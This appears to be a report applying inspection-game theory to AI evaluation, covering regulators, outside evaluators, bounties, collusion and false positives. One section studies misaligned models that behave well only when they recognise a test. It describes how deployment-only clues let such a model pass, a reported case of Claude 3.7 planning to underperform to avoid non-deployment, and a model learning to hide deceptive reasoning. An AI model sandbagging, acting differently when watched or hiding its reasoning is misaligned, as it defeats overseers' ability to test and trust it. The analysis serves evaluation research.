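The theory assumes each side predicts the other's behaviour very well. Rauhut and Junker tested this with 196 people in a laboratory at the University of Leipzig. Half could steal money from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them and earned a reward for catching a thief. A thief gained 5 points from each theft, and the penalty for being caught was either 6 or 25 points. Everyone played 15 rounds with each penalty, some starting with the low penalty and some with the high.

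With these payoffs, the theory predicts that people steal half the time whatever the penalty, and that inspections fall from 83% to 20% when the penalty rises. Inspections fell by less than predicted, so stealing became less worthwhile, and theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not the perfect strategists the theory assumes.

The results of *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) were further from the paradox. In groups of three, one participant could take 1,500 points meant for a charity, and another, the enforcer, chose the probability of detection, paying more for a higher one. Enforcers monitored more at higher penalties when a participant had chosen the penalty, but their monitoring did not change with the penalty when a computer drew it at random.

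This experiment was not a direct test of the inspection game, since people played only once and the enforcers may have been protecting the charity. But it also measured how much monitoring potential thieves expected, which matters for any deterrent. They saw the penalty but not the probability of detection, and on average they did not expect more monitoring when the penalty was higher. If a regulator raises fines and adds inspectors without announcing them, the extra inspectors may therefore deter few people.

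Fines also worked in *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014), but standard theory predicts that they should in that version of the game.

The experiment closest to the commitment problem is *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory* (Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx, 2015). It concerned an agency that might announce a high inspection rate and then secretly inspect less to save money. The agency could either inspect polluters at random or measure overall pollution first and then decide whom to inspect. Measuring first improved the outcome, but by less than expected when the agency could not commit.

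These experiments give good reason to doubt the theory's prediction that larger penalties have no effect on carelessness. They give less reason to doubt the value of commitment, because a threat to inspect must still be credible. A large AI company may also behave more as the theory predicts than strangers playing 15 rounds do, because it can study a regulator for years and pay people to forecast what the regulator will do.

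### When the model is the one being tested

An AI model might also behave well only when it expects to be checked. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a tester who must decide whether to deploy a model that may be misaligned, meaning that its goal differs from the tester's. The tester cannot punish the model or limit what it does once deployed, and can only run tests that imitate the real task and decide based on the results.

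The model acts well or badly in each test, and again if it is deployed. Only its action in deployment has consequences. The tester gains G if the deployed model acts well and loses 1 if it acts badly. An aligned model has the same preferences as the tester. A misaligned model gains V (R in Chen and colleagues' notation) from acting badly in deployment and loses 1 from acting well. If the tester does not deploy the model, everyone gets zero.

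If a misaligned model can recognise tests, it behaves well in every test and badly in deployment. Aligned models also pass every test, so the tester cannot use the results to tell the two apart.

Suppose the model cannot tell a test from deployment and does not remember earlier tests. This is called imperfect recall, and a tester can impose it by running fresh copies of the model on tasks that look real. The model then has to act well with the same probability every time. The tester never deploys a model that always acts badly, and a misaligned model that always acts well gets deployed but then loses 1, so a misaligned model does best by acting well some of the time.

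Let V = 4, and suppose the tester runs N tests and deploys the model only if it passes all of them. The misaligned model's best probability of acting well is

N / (N + 1) × V / (V + 1).

With one test, the model has a 40% chance of passing. With 10 tests, its chance of passing each one is 73%, but it has to be lucky on all ten, so it passes them all only 4% of the time. With 20 tests, it passes them all 0.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this screening.

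The tests also make the model behave better if it is deployed, an effect called disciplining. In deployment, the model loses 1 by acting well and gains V = 4 by acting badly, so it would accept deployment as long as it had to act well no more than V/(V + 1) = 80% of the time. The tester gains from deployment only if the model acts well more than 1/(G + 1) of the time.

If G = 0.2, the tester needs the misaligned model to act well more than 83% of the time. The model will not act well that often, so the tester can do no better than screen it out. If G = 1, the tester needs only 50%, so it can do better by running many tests and promising to deploy any model that acts well in at least, say, 79% of them. The misaligned model then acts well slightly more often than that, gets deployed, and does the tester more good than harm.

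Chen and colleagues tabulate what the tester can achieve. Here are their results with numbers added, for a 40% prior probability that the model is misaligned. The figures are the tester's expected payoffs, or the limits they approach as the number of tests grows.

| | Tester can commit | Tester cannot commit, model has imperfect recall | Tester cannot commit, model has perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
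| **G = 0.2** | 0.12 (perfect screening) | 0.12 (perfect screening) | 0 (never deploys) |
| **G = 1** | 0.84 (maximal disciplining) | 0.60 (perfect screening) | 0.20 (deploys on its prior belief) |

With perfect recall, the model remembers how many tests it has taken. A tester that can commit still gets the same payoffs by choosing the number of tests at random. For example, it could draw a number from 0 to 99, run that many tests, and deploy the model if it passes them all. When G = 0.2, a misaligned model would do best to act badly straight away, and the tester would catch it unless the number was 0. But if the number is 0, the tester has to deploy a model it has never tested, and a tester that thought misalignment likely would rather run a test first.

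Without commitment, this plan fails. There is some last possible task, and a misaligned model that reaches it knows that it has been deployed and acts badly. A tester who foresees this will deploy the model at that point only if the tester was already confident enough in it before any tests, because passing earlier tests never makes the model more likely to be aligned than it was at the start. The same argument then applies to the task before, and so on back to the first, so the tester has only its prior belief to go on.

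With imperfect recall, screening still works because the tester has no reason to break its word. A model that acted badly in a test is certainly misaligned, and when G = 0.2 the tester does not want a misaligned model.

Disciplining is different. When G = 1, a misaligned model that acts well 80% of the time is worth deploying, so the tester would like to deploy it whatever the tests show. But a model that expects this has no reason to act well. In equilibrium, it acts well half the time, which makes the tester indifferent about deploying it. Similarly, the developers in the inspection game are careless 5% of the time, the rate at which the inspector is indifferent about inspecting.

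Chen and colleagues deliberately choose a difficult case, in which the misaligned model does not prefer acting well in deployment to not being deployed at all. If it did, the tester could get it to act well every time, whether or not the tester could commit to inspecting.

However, these analyses leave out what happens after a model fails. If the developer would then train another model with similar goals, a misaligned model might have less reason to pass, and the tests would have less influence on its behavior.

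### Whether a test can pass for the real thing

These results depend mostly on imperfect recall, so it matters how closely a test can imitate deployment. The model can have some clues about whether it is being tested. Chen and colleagues show that screening still works with enough tests if every clue the model might see in deployment also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability.

The danger comes from clues that appear only in deployment. In the example with V = 4, suppose that 30% of real tasks contain such a clue. The misaligned model could act badly only when it saw the clue. It would then pass every test and still gain 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 on average from deployment. If the clue appeared in fewer than 20% of real tasks, the model would lose more than it gained from this strategy, so it would have to take some risks in tests as well.

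*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much the value of a test can depend on whether the model recognises it. A company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, and runs it on 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time, whether or not it was being tested, then passing every test reduces the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. The probability stays at 50% if a misaligned assistant can recognise the tests and behave well in them.

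They also describe an early case of a model changing its behaviour because it suspected a test. Claude 3.7 had read that a high score on a biology test would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that this looked like a test of its ethics. It gave the right answers instead, but they are weak evidence of what it would have done if it had not become suspicious.

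The same doubt would arise if a developer's new model behaved better in tests than the old one but its outputs also mentioned more often that it was being tested. Some of the improvement might be real, and some might come from the model detecting the test.

Whether a model says it is being tested is imperfect evidence of whether it can recognise a test. A model that says this equally often in tests and in real use cannot tell the two apart, and a misaligned model that mistakes real work for a test will behave well. So evaluators need to know how often models say this in deployment as well as in tests. But a model may recognise a test without saying so. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning, and the model learned to hide the reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

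Chen and colleagues also assume that the tester can always tell whether the model acted well in a test. Their scheme would still work if the tester missed some bad actions at random. If it missed 30% of them, a misaligned model with V = 4, which acts well at most 80% of the time, would pass each test at most 86% of the time, and its chance of passing 100 tests would be less than one in a million. But if the tester never recognises a particular kind of bad action, the model can choose that kind every time and pass. Wrongly failing good actions also matters, since a tester that did so 1% of the time would reject 63% of aligned models over the same 100 tests.

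Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions suit some tasks much better than others. A tester can check a mathematical proof, and a request for a proof looks much the same in a test as in real use. Judging a plan that takes months to carry out is far harder, as is building a convincing imitation of the company that would carry it out. They suspect that the most economically valuable tasks may often be the hardest to judge and simulate.

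## When handing inspection to an outsider restores commitment

A regulator that expects to stop inspecting once developers are careful can hand the decision to an outside evaluator and fix the evaluator's pay in advance. If the evaluator earns enough from inspecting, it will continue after the regulator would have stopped. Similarly, a developer can hire an evaluator in January to run a test in June that the developer would by then rather skip.

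An outside evaluator can restore commitment as long as it gains from inspecting at a time when whoever hires it would not. It does not need to be more skilled or more honest than they are.

### Paying for findings and paying for work

In the inspection game, an inspection costs 2 and catches a careless developer 80% of the time. The regulator gains 50 from each catch, so inspecting is worthwhile only if at least 5% of models come from careless developers. No contract can raise that gain, because it is the value of the harm prevented.

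Suppose the regulator hands the decision to an evaluator that pays for its own inspections and receives 200 for each case of carelessness it proves. Carelessness then settles at the level where the evaluator breaks even:

2 / (0.8 × 200) = 1.25%.

The inspection rate stays at 12.5%, because it depends only on the developer's saving, the penalty and the detection rate. Over 100 models, the evaluator spends 25 on inspections and earns 25 in bounties on average. About 1.1 careless models get through and cause 56 in harm. With the inspection spending, the total cost is 81, compared with 250 when the regulator decided for itself.

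The regulator pays a bounty of 200 for a finding that is worth 50 to it, so each payment looks like a bad bargain when it is due. But the prospect of the bounty keeps the evaluator looking and most developers careful, so the arrangement depends on the regulator being unable to refuse to pay.

A larger bounty would reduce carelessness further, but no bounty would eliminate it. At a bounty of 1,000, carelessness would still be 0.25%. If every developer were careful, an evaluator paid only for findings would spend 2 on each inspection and earn nothing. It would then stop inspecting, and some developers would become careless again.

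Paying the evaluator for each inspection, whatever it finds, can eliminate carelessness among developers. Suppose the regulator randomly selects 13 of every 100 finished models and pays the evaluator 2.5 for each inspection it can document. The evaluator makes a profit of 0.5 on every inspection whether or not it finds a problem, so it keeps inspecting. As in the earlier example, a 13% inspection rate is enough to make every developer careful.

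| Who decides, and on what terms | Careless models per 100 | Harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator that cannot commit | 5 | 225 | 250 |
| Evaluator that earns 200 per proven finding | 1.25 | 56 | 81 |
| Evaluator that earns 2.5 per documented inspection | 0 | 0 | 32.5 |
| Regulator that can commit | 0 | 0 | 26 |

Agarwal and colleagues derive the same limit for an AI auditor that checks another AI system's answers. If the system being checked gains something from bad answers, the two can settle into a state with no bad answers only if auditing a good answer leaves the auditor no worse off.

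An evaluator paid for work can document an inspection without trying hard, so its effort is a hidden action too. The regulator can ask for transcripts and tests that others can re-run, and it can add a bounty for findings. But if developers are careful, the evaluator will rarely collect the bounty, so it has little reason to try harder.

### Tax audits and public totals

Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, formally model how delegation can replace commitment in tax enforcement. The government in their model wants to maximize its citizens' total welfare. It can commit to the totals of its audit policy, which the public can check, but not to how it divides the audit budget in detail, because nobody outside the government can verify that.

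If the government keeps control of the audits, committing to the totals does not give it the welfare it could reach with full commitment. It does reach that level if it hands control to a manager whose pay depends only on those same totals. The manager's contract uses only information the government could have used in its own promise, so the improvement comes from giving the decision to someone with different incentives.

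An AI regulator could run into a similar problem. Suppose that 50 of 100 models are chatbots, which cost 1 each to inspect, and the other 50 are agents, which cost 3 each. The regulator promises 13 inspections and inspects only chatbots, which costs 13 instead of the 39 it would cost to inspect only agents. This keeps the promise, but the developers of agents soon learn that nobody inspects their models. An evaluator whose pay rose with the total penalties collected would start inspecting agents as soon as their developers became careless. The regulator can adjust the evaluator's pay until it divides inspections sensibly between the two groups, but the regulator can't adjust its own preferences in the same way.

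### One payment for two purposes

When the same principal pays and monitors an agent, paying well can conflict with monitoring credibly. *On the Role of Commitment in a Class of Signaling Problems* (Jost, 1994) analyses a principal that pays an agent to work hard and can check on the agent at a cost. To make checking credible, the principal has to pay the agent more when it does not check, by exactly the cost of a check. If a check costs 2 and the principal pays 100 after a check, it must pay 102 without one, so that skipping the check saves nothing.

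This contract is awkward because it pays less after a check confirms good work, the opposite of what a principal would do if it could commit. As checks become more expensive, a principal that can't commit also has to check more often, whereas one that can commit would check less.

Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, shows that a principal profits from hiring a supervisor to monitor an agent's hidden action. In the model, the principal and the supervisor have the same monitoring technology, so the gain cannot come from the supervisor's expertise. Whoever monitors learns the result privately, and neither can commit to monitoring.

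Strausz gives two reasons. The first, which he calls the incentive effect, is that a principal with a supervisor can better regulate everyone's incentives. In the inspection game, for instance, the regulator could set the developer's penalty at 100 and the evaluator's bounty at 200, but its own gain from catching the developer was fixed at 50.

Through the commitment effect, a principal that uses an outside supervisor can credibly promise kinds of pay that it could not promise alone. Suppose a principal offers a bonus of 20 for careful work and alone sees the result of the check. It could claim to have seen carelessness and keep the 20, so the agent has little reason to trust the offer. A supervisor who does not keep the money has no such motive to lie. A developer might likewise trust a test more if the body running it did not collect the fines.

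Strausz then lets the supervisor and the agent collude. Collusion limits the rewards the principal can usefully offer and so weakens the commitment effect, but delegation remains profitable because of the incentive effect.

But delegation is not always better. Khalil, Lawarree and Scott (2013), in *Private Monitoring, Collusion and the Timing of Information*, compare a principal that might lie about what it saw with an outside monitor that might take bribes. If the information arrives after the agent has done the work, the two arrangements perform equally well when arranging a bribe costs nothing, and the outside monitor is better when it costs anything.

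If the information arrives earlier, the principal can do better alone by shrinking the project when the news is bad. This hurts the agent, but the principal loses output too, so it has no reason to invent bad news. A regulator that valued a new model might be credible for the same reason if it restricted the release after a worrying test. But Khalil and colleagues assume the information is free, so their principal may be tempted to lie about a result, but not to save money by skipping the inspection, which is the main temptation for regulators and developers here.

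### A developer that hires an evaluator

The developer in the earlier example gains 7.5 on average from examining its model and 10 from customers' belief that it will. It would therefore pay an outsider up to 17.5 for an examination that customers trusted. If the examination also costs the outsider 9, any price between 9 and 17.5 leaves both better off.

Suppose the developer and the evaluator agree on a fee of 12. The developer receives 10 from customers, pays the fee and expects to lose 2.5 from delays. Its expected payoff is therefore −4.5, compared with −10 without the evaluator. The evaluator makes a profit of 3.

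All this depends on whether the developer can cancel the examination once customers have paid. If it can cancel without owing the evaluator anything, it will, because cancelling saves it 12 and the examination is worth only 7.5 to it. Customers who expect this will not pay the extra 10, so the developer is no better off than before. A cancellation fee of more than 4.5 would stop the developer from cancelling unilaterally.

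### A public mandate that nobody can quietly undo

Delegation changes behaviour only through what other people expect, so they need to know the evaluator's mandate (its duties, powers and pay). Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show in *Observable Contracts* that if everyone knows the contracts the players in a game have signed with their delegates, any outcome that cannot be improved for one player without hurting another can become the only equilibrium.

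Secret contracts are much weaker commitments. Michael Katz showed in 1991 that delegation through contracts nobody else can see leaves a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged, as Koçkesen and Ok (2002) recount in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*. Whatever outsiders believe about the contract, the party writing it can privately choose the terms that suit it best.

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which delegation can still help when nobody can observe it. Whether it helps depends on how likely others are to find out, whether the parties might deal with each other again, and whether the delegate follows instructions or responds to its own incentives.

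In an example from Koçkesen and Ok, one player can offer another $1 or $5 out of $6 and keep the rest, but if the second player refuses, both get nothing. A player who responds in person will accept $1. Suppose the responder hires an agent who gets paid only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. If the proposer can see this contract, the offer will be $5. If the proposer can see only that there is an agent, the offer will be $5 only if the proposer thinks the agent is at least 80% likely to reject $1. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer should think so, because nobody would pay an agent to accept an offer they could have accepted themselves for free.

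A developer with a secret contract cannot rely on this argument. If customers would believe the developer whether the examination was full or cursory, it has a good reason to buy a cursory one. Customers can infer little about the contract's terms from knowing that the developer hired an evaluator.

Even a modest chance that customers will see the contract can help, though. Suppose the developer can choose between a real examination at cost and a free sham. If customers never see the contract, the sham leaves the developer 1.5 better off. But if they might see it before paying, choosing the sham risks losing the 10, and the developer prefers the real examination once the chance of their seeing it is above 15%.

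Publishing the contract doesn't help if the parties can later change it in private. Suppose the developer has already paid the evaluator 12 and cannot demand it back. The examination is worth 7.5 to the developer and would cost the evaluator 9, so together they gain 1.5 by dropping it. If the evaluator refunds 8, the developer gets 8 instead of 7.5 and the evaluator keeps 4 instead of 3. Only the customers, who have no say in the change, lose.

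Someone else must therefore guard the contract against changes. The contract might require the evaluator to tell customers about any change in time for them to withdraw their 10, or an accreditor might penalise evaluators that drop examinations. Koçkesen and Ok's result likewise assumes that the principal and the delegate do not renegotiate after the game begins.

The mandate also has to come early. *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012) considers a supervisor whose information nobody can verify and who may make side deals with the agent. It finds that the supervisor is useful only if the principal appoints it before the agent acts. A regulator that calls in an evaluator after an accident may learn what went wrong, but the evaluation comes too late to make the developer more careful with that model.

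### Different interests, secure access and someone to tell

An evaluator with the same preferences as the regulator would not solve the commitment problem. If it also gained 50 from a catch and paid 2 for an inspection, carelessness would settle at 5% again. An inspection unit inside the regulator could have this problem if it had to answer for the same budget. Even public-spirited inspectors might decide that the money would do more good elsewhere once developers were behaving well.

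The evaluator's interests must also differ from the developer's in a way that makes the evaluator more willing to inspect. A developer's own safety team may have separate managers, but if its members hold stock that would lose value in a delay, they will share the developer's reluctance to inspect. An outside evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract may be reluctant too.

Pay cannot make up for poor access. Suppose the evaluator earns 200 per finding, but the developer can shut off its account or withhold internal records whenever the questions become awkward. If this reduces the detection rate from 80% to 20%, carelessness rises from 1.25% to

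2 / (0.2 × 200) = 5%,

which cancels the whole benefit of the larger reward. The evaluator would also have to inspect half of all models, instead of one in eight, to deter carelessness. A contract that guarantees the fee but leaves access to the developer's goodwill therefore guarantees very little.

The findings must also reach someone who can act on them. The developer in the earlier example would lose 250 by delaying and 200 by releasing a dangerous model, so if the evaluator reports only to the developer's executives, they will release the model anyway. They would still release it if customers learned of the findings and only withdrew their extra 10. A regulator that could block the release, or fine the developer more than 50 for going ahead, would change the decision.

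### Side deals between evaluator and developer

A developer facing a penalty of 100 would pay the evaluator up to 100 to hide a finding. If the evaluator's bounty for reporting it is 50, a bribe of 75 would leave each of them 25 better off. If the bounty is at least 100, the developer would not pay a bribe that exceeds it.

A large bounty also tempts the developer and evaluator to collude. With a bounty of 200, the developer could be careless on purpose and hand the evaluator the proof. The developer would save 10 and pay 100, and the evaluator would spend 2 and collect 200, leaving them 108 to share at the regulator's expense. The risk of collusion can therefore limit how large the bounty should be. With a bounty of 100, the developer would be careless 2.5% of the time instead of 1.25%, but the pair would gain only 8 from staging a finding, so a modest risk of exposure should deter them.

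The form of the evidence affects how much damage collusion can do. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) finds that the possibility of collusion does not make the principal worse off if the supervisor's report consists of "hard" information. A transcript of a model writing attack code, which anyone with access can reproduce, is harder evidence than an opinion that a company's safety culture is weak.

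The evaluator might also agree not to inspect at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from the usual deal to misreport a result, and find that the principal can ignore deals not to inspect if monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost. In the example, a developer would pay up to 10 in advance for a promise not to inspect. But with a bounty of 100, an evaluator that took the money could expect to earn another 78 by inspecting anyway, and no court would enforce the promise. The deal therefore has its own commitment problem, although an evaluator and a developer that have worked together for years may trust each other enough to overcome it.

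Giving evaluators something to lose also makes collusion less attractive. *Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors* (1989) proposes that a government let tax auditors earn unusually high profits and revoke the licences of any it catches helping people evade tax. In that theory, the threat keeps taxpayers honest with few audits. An evaluator that earned a profit of 0.5 on each of 13 inspections a year would risk losing 65 over ten years in exchange for its share of a deal worth 8 or 10.

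Preventing collusion can make a contract harder to stick to. In *Collusion and Renegotiation in a Principal-Supervisor-Agent Relationship* (1995), Strausz explains that the best contract for ruling out collusion is wasteful after the fact, so the parties will want to renegotiate it. If they can, the principal's best contract is sometimes one that leads to collusion. In *Delegation and Opportunism*, Vafaï finds that delegated monitoring beats a principal's own monitoring as long as only one form of opportunism is possible. That condition is hard for a real evaluator to meet, because several kinds of misconduct may be possible at once.

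### Whether delegation only moves the problem

Somebody still has to commit to the evaluator's mandate. A regulator that would break a promise to inspect might also break a promise to pay for inspections, and a legislature might cut the funding. Delegation helps only if cancelling the mandate is harder than skipping an inspection.

Cancelling the evaluator's contract is usually harder than skipping an inspection, partly because a regulator can skip one inspection without visibly breaking its promise, while every developer hears about a cancelled contract. Cancelling saves at most 32.5 per 100 models, but once developers know, the cost of the next 100 models rises from 32.5 to 250. A regulator that cares at all about those next 100 models has a good reason to keep the contract.

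A contract also gives the evaluator a reason to enforce it. No particular person loses money when a regulator skips an inspection, but an evaluator that isn't paid for work it has done can sue.

The promise can also be smaller. *Open Problems*, a research agenda on the limits of evaluation, describes a result for the Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another who might betray them. Without testing, cooperation requires a commitment strong enough to outweigh the whole temptation to betray. When testing is possible, the evaluator needs to commit only to running the test, which means covering only its cost. Attempts to extend the result to other games have so far failed.

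The developer is in a similar position. To reassure customers without an examination, it might have to guarantee them against about 200 of damage, but with an examination at cost, it only has to resist a temptation worth 1.5.

*Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) studies a buyer of AI-written code who cannot see which model the supplier used. The buyer can compile the code for free or pay a human expert to review it. If the buyer can commit to reviewing with a set probability, there is no best contract, because the buyer can always save money by reviewing less often and promising more when a review goes well. A best contract does exist if the buyer cannot make that commitment, or if the payment after a review may not exceed the payment without one. A regulator could likewise promise an evaluator an enormous bounty that it would almost never have to pay, but the larger the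 bounty, the more reason the evaluator would have to doubt that the regulator would pay it.

Committing to a mandate is easier than committing to each inspection when the mandate is public, covers many models, has secure funding and takes time to change. It is not much easier when the evaluator needs a new contract for every model, because a developer that dislikes one report can choose a different evaluator for the next model without breaking any promise.

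### Bonds, laws and public records

Instead of hiring an evaluator, a developer could post a bond, a sum of money that it forfeits if it breaks its promise. In the example, a bond of just over 1.5 would be enough if a skipped examination was always discovered. But discovering it usually requires an outside examiner.

The developer could instead forfeit the bond whenever the model caused an incident, so nobody would have to judge the developer's effort. A developer that skipped the examination would have a 5% chance of an incident, so the bond would have to exceed 30 to deter this. A cursory check is more tempting, because it leaves the developer 2.5 better off than a full examination and reduces the chance of an incident to 3%. Deterring it would take a bond of more than 83. The developer would have to tie up that money for as long as the model was in use, and customers would still learn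 about a danger only after it had done harm. A smaller bond that depended on an evaluator's report would avoid both problems, provided the report was reliable.

A statute can require examinations that no developer would choose to pay for, including those that mainly protect strangers. It is also harder to cancel than a contract, since legislators must vote in public. But someone still has to check compliance, and if that is a regulator free to decide when to inspect, the same inspection game arises. Legislators are also slow to update technical rules. They may do better to write the evaluator's access, funding and reporting duties into law and leave the tests to people who can revise them for each new model.

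A developer could also publish a record of its tests so that anyone could check them. This requires no trust in a paid evaluator, and it works well if outsiders can easily repeat the tests. It works even better if the developer announces the tests in advance, because readers can then see which results are missing.

However, a published record, like a model card, reveals little about effort, and some of the most important results are unsafe to publish. A transcript of a model explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous could help the people the test was meant to guard against. Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise them. A developer could publish the dates, methods and overall scores, and let an evaluator examine the transcripts in private.

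## What false positives do to incentives

In the examples so far, inspections sometimes missed a careless developer but never flagged a careful one. Real tests can also flag careful developers. Such a false positive harms the developer that receives it, and the possibility of one changes how developers, regulators and evaluators behave before any test happens.

### Punishing careful developers weakens deterrence

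In the inspection game, a developer saved c = 10 by being careless. An inspection caught carelessness with probability t = 0.8, and a developer who was caught faced a penalty of F = 100. Now suppose an inspection also flags a careful developer with probability f = 0.1, with the same penalty.

A careless developer that faces an inspection expects to pay 80, and a careful one expects to pay 10. Being careful therefore reduces the expected penalty by only 70. To keep developers careful, the probability of an inspection must be at least

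c / ((t − f)F) = 10 / 70 = 14.3%,

instead of 12.5%. If f exceeded 0.7, even certain inspection would not deter anyone, because being careful would reduce the expected penalty by less than the 10 it costs.

Deterrence depends only on the difference t − f, so flagging ten more careful developers in every hundred weakens it as much as missing ten more careless ones. A test that caught 70% of careless developers and never flagged a careful one would also require an inspection rate of 14.3%. Ivan Png showed this equivalence for courts in *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986), and the result is now part of the standard economic theory of law enforcement, including Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's account. A policymaker who cared only about deterrence would therefore be indifferent between convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one, as Rizzolli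 and Stanca (2012) explain in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*.

This matters when choosing a test's cut-off. Suppose a lower cut-off raises the true-positive rate t from 0.8 to 0.9 and the false-positive rate f from 0.1 to 0.3. The test catches more careless developers, but it deters carelessness less well because t − f falls from 0.7 to 0.6. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a method for making this choice, developed by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir. For each false-positive rate, the inspector finds the test that catches the most violations when the other side picks the violation that is hardest to detect. The inspector then compares the results and chooses a rate.

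Png's result has exceptions. Rizzolli and Stanca mention an argument by Lando that punishing the wrong person for a real crime need not weaken deterrence. For example, investigators might trace a cyberattack to the wrong company's model. If careful and careless developers run the same risk of being wrongly blamed, that risk gives nobody a reason to be careless. A test that reports a nonexistent danger is different, because developers can avoid some penalties by making their models safer, and false positives reduce how much they gain by doing so.

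The two errors also stop being equivalent if people are risk-averse, meaning that they would give up some money on average to avoid a gamble. Rizzolli and Stanca show that wrongful punishment then weakens deterrence more than wrongful acquittal does, because an honest person has forgone the proceeds of the crime and a fine hurts more when one has less money. By the same reasoning, false positives should matter most to small developers that a single penalty could ruin.

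They tested this on students at the University of Milan-Bicocca. Each student had €10 and could steal €10 from somebody else, at the risk of a €10 fine. When all thieves but no honest students had to pay the fine, 29% of students stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When all thieves paid but half of the honest students had to pay too, 87% stole. In a second experiment, in which 144 students made one decision each, the last two figures were 75% and 92%.

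The difference between the two errors disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca adjusted the students' starting money so that stealing offered the same gain in utility in both cases. This suggests that the students minded the size of the loss and did not also mind that the punishment was unjust. But the experiments probably overstate how much errors matter in general, because the fine only equalled the amount stolen. Theft therefore broke even without errors, and any error made it profitable.

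### When false alarms cost the inspector

Suppose each false alarm lowers the inspector's payoff by W = 20. A regulator, for example, might have to spend staff time on an appeal or take the blame for delaying a useful product. The payoffs in the inspection game are now as follows.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | Developer −10, inspector −4 | Developer 0, inspector 0 |
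| **Developer is careless** | Developer −70, inspector +38 | Developer +10, inspector 0 |

Inspecting a careful developer costs the inspector 4 instead of 2, because it pays m = 2 for the inspection and has a 10% chance of losing another 20. It gains R = 50 from each catch, as before. The inspector breaks even when the probability of carelessness is

(m + fW) / (tR + fW) = (2 + 2) / (40 + 2) = 9.5%,

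compared with 5% without false positives. Over 100 models, the total cost of harm, inspections and false alarms is 476, up from 250. The false alarms themselves account for only 26 of that. Most of the increase is harm from developers that are careless because the inspector has become more reluctant to inspect.

The same formula appears in Agarwal and colleagues' theory of an AI auditor that checks another system's answers. The more the auditor loses by challenging a good answer, the more bad answers the other system gives in equilibrium. Designers may still want the auditor to bear this loss, because every challenge sets off an expensive procedure, such as a debate between models.

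Making inspections cheaper would not solve the problem. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, considers a state that has signed an arms control treaty and an inspector that can check on it for free. If there are no false alarms and the test is sensitive enough, the state always complies. If there are false alarms and they harm both sides, the state does not always comply in equilibrium. If it did, inspections could produce only false alarms, so the inspector would stop inspecting. In the example with AI developers, 4.8% would be careless even if inspections were free.

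Commitment solves this problem in another version of Avenhaus's game, where the inspector always inspects and credibly announces its test's false-alarm rate in advance. The inspector has to accept some false alarms, because in this theory a test that never raised a false alarm would never detect a violation either. If the inspector announces the right rate, the state complies and accepts an occasional false accusation.

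An AI regulator that could commit to inspecting 15% of models would likewise make every developer careful. Over 100 models, it would spend 30 on inspections and lose 30 to false alarms, for a total of 60 instead of 476. Commitment therefore saves 416, compared with 224 without false positives. For the same reason, false positives make it more valuable to hire an outside evaluator at a fixed fee per inspection, as long as the regulator cannot cancel the contract after an embarrassing mistake.

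### Why developers avoid noisy tests

False positives also affect whether developers examine their own models. In the earlier example, with p = 0.05, L = 200 and D = 50, an error-free examination was worth 7.5 to the developer. If it cost e = 5 instead of 9, the developer would run it without any promise to customers.

Now suppose the test catches 80% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones, and that the developer delays whenever it sees a flag. The test is worth running only if

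pt(L − D) ≥ e + (1 − p)fD.

The left side is 0.05 × 0.8 × 150 = 6. The right side is larger, at 5 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 50 = 9.75, because the model is probably safe and the test might delay it unnecessarily. The developer therefore does not run the test. With the same detection rate, it would run the test only if the false positive rate f were below about 2.1%.

False positives matter much more than missed dangers in this decision, because 19 models in 20 are safe. Each extra percentage point of f leaves the developer 0.475 worse off, while each percentage point lost from t leaves it 0.075 worse off. A developer choosing a test for its own use will therefore tend to prefer one that rarely raises an alarm, even if it misses many dangerous models.

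False positives can thus create a commitment problem where there was none. The developer would run the perfect test for its own benefit, but running the noisy one would leave it 3.75 worse off than skipping it. If customers would pay more than 3.75 for the assurance, the developer would want to promise in January to run the test, but when June came it would prefer to skip it.

Developers with the safest models have the most reason to avoid a noisy test. If a model has only a 1% chance of being dangerous, the developer gains 1.2 from catching dangers and loses 4.95 to needless delays, so it would refuse even a free test. If the chance is 10%, the developer gains 12 and loses 9.5, so it runs the test. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a developer that declines a noisy test has something to hide.

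A flag may also be too weak to act on. In the example with a 5% chance of danger, a flag raises the probability to about 30%. The developer then expects to lose 59 by releasing the model and 50 by delaying it, so it delays. If f were above about 12.6%, the probability after a flag would be below 25%, and a developer that was free to choose would release the model anyway, making the test useless to it.

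### Paying for flags

In the earlier example, an evaluator earned 200 for each case of carelessness it proved. If it instead earned 200 for every flag, proven or not, inspecting a careful developer would cost it 2 and earn it 20 on average, so it would inspect every developer.

This would make every developer careful, since carelessness saves 10 but raises the expected penalty by 70. But the evaluator would still flag 10 out of every 100 careful developers. The regulator would pay 2,000 for these false flags, and the developers would pay 1,000 in penalties.

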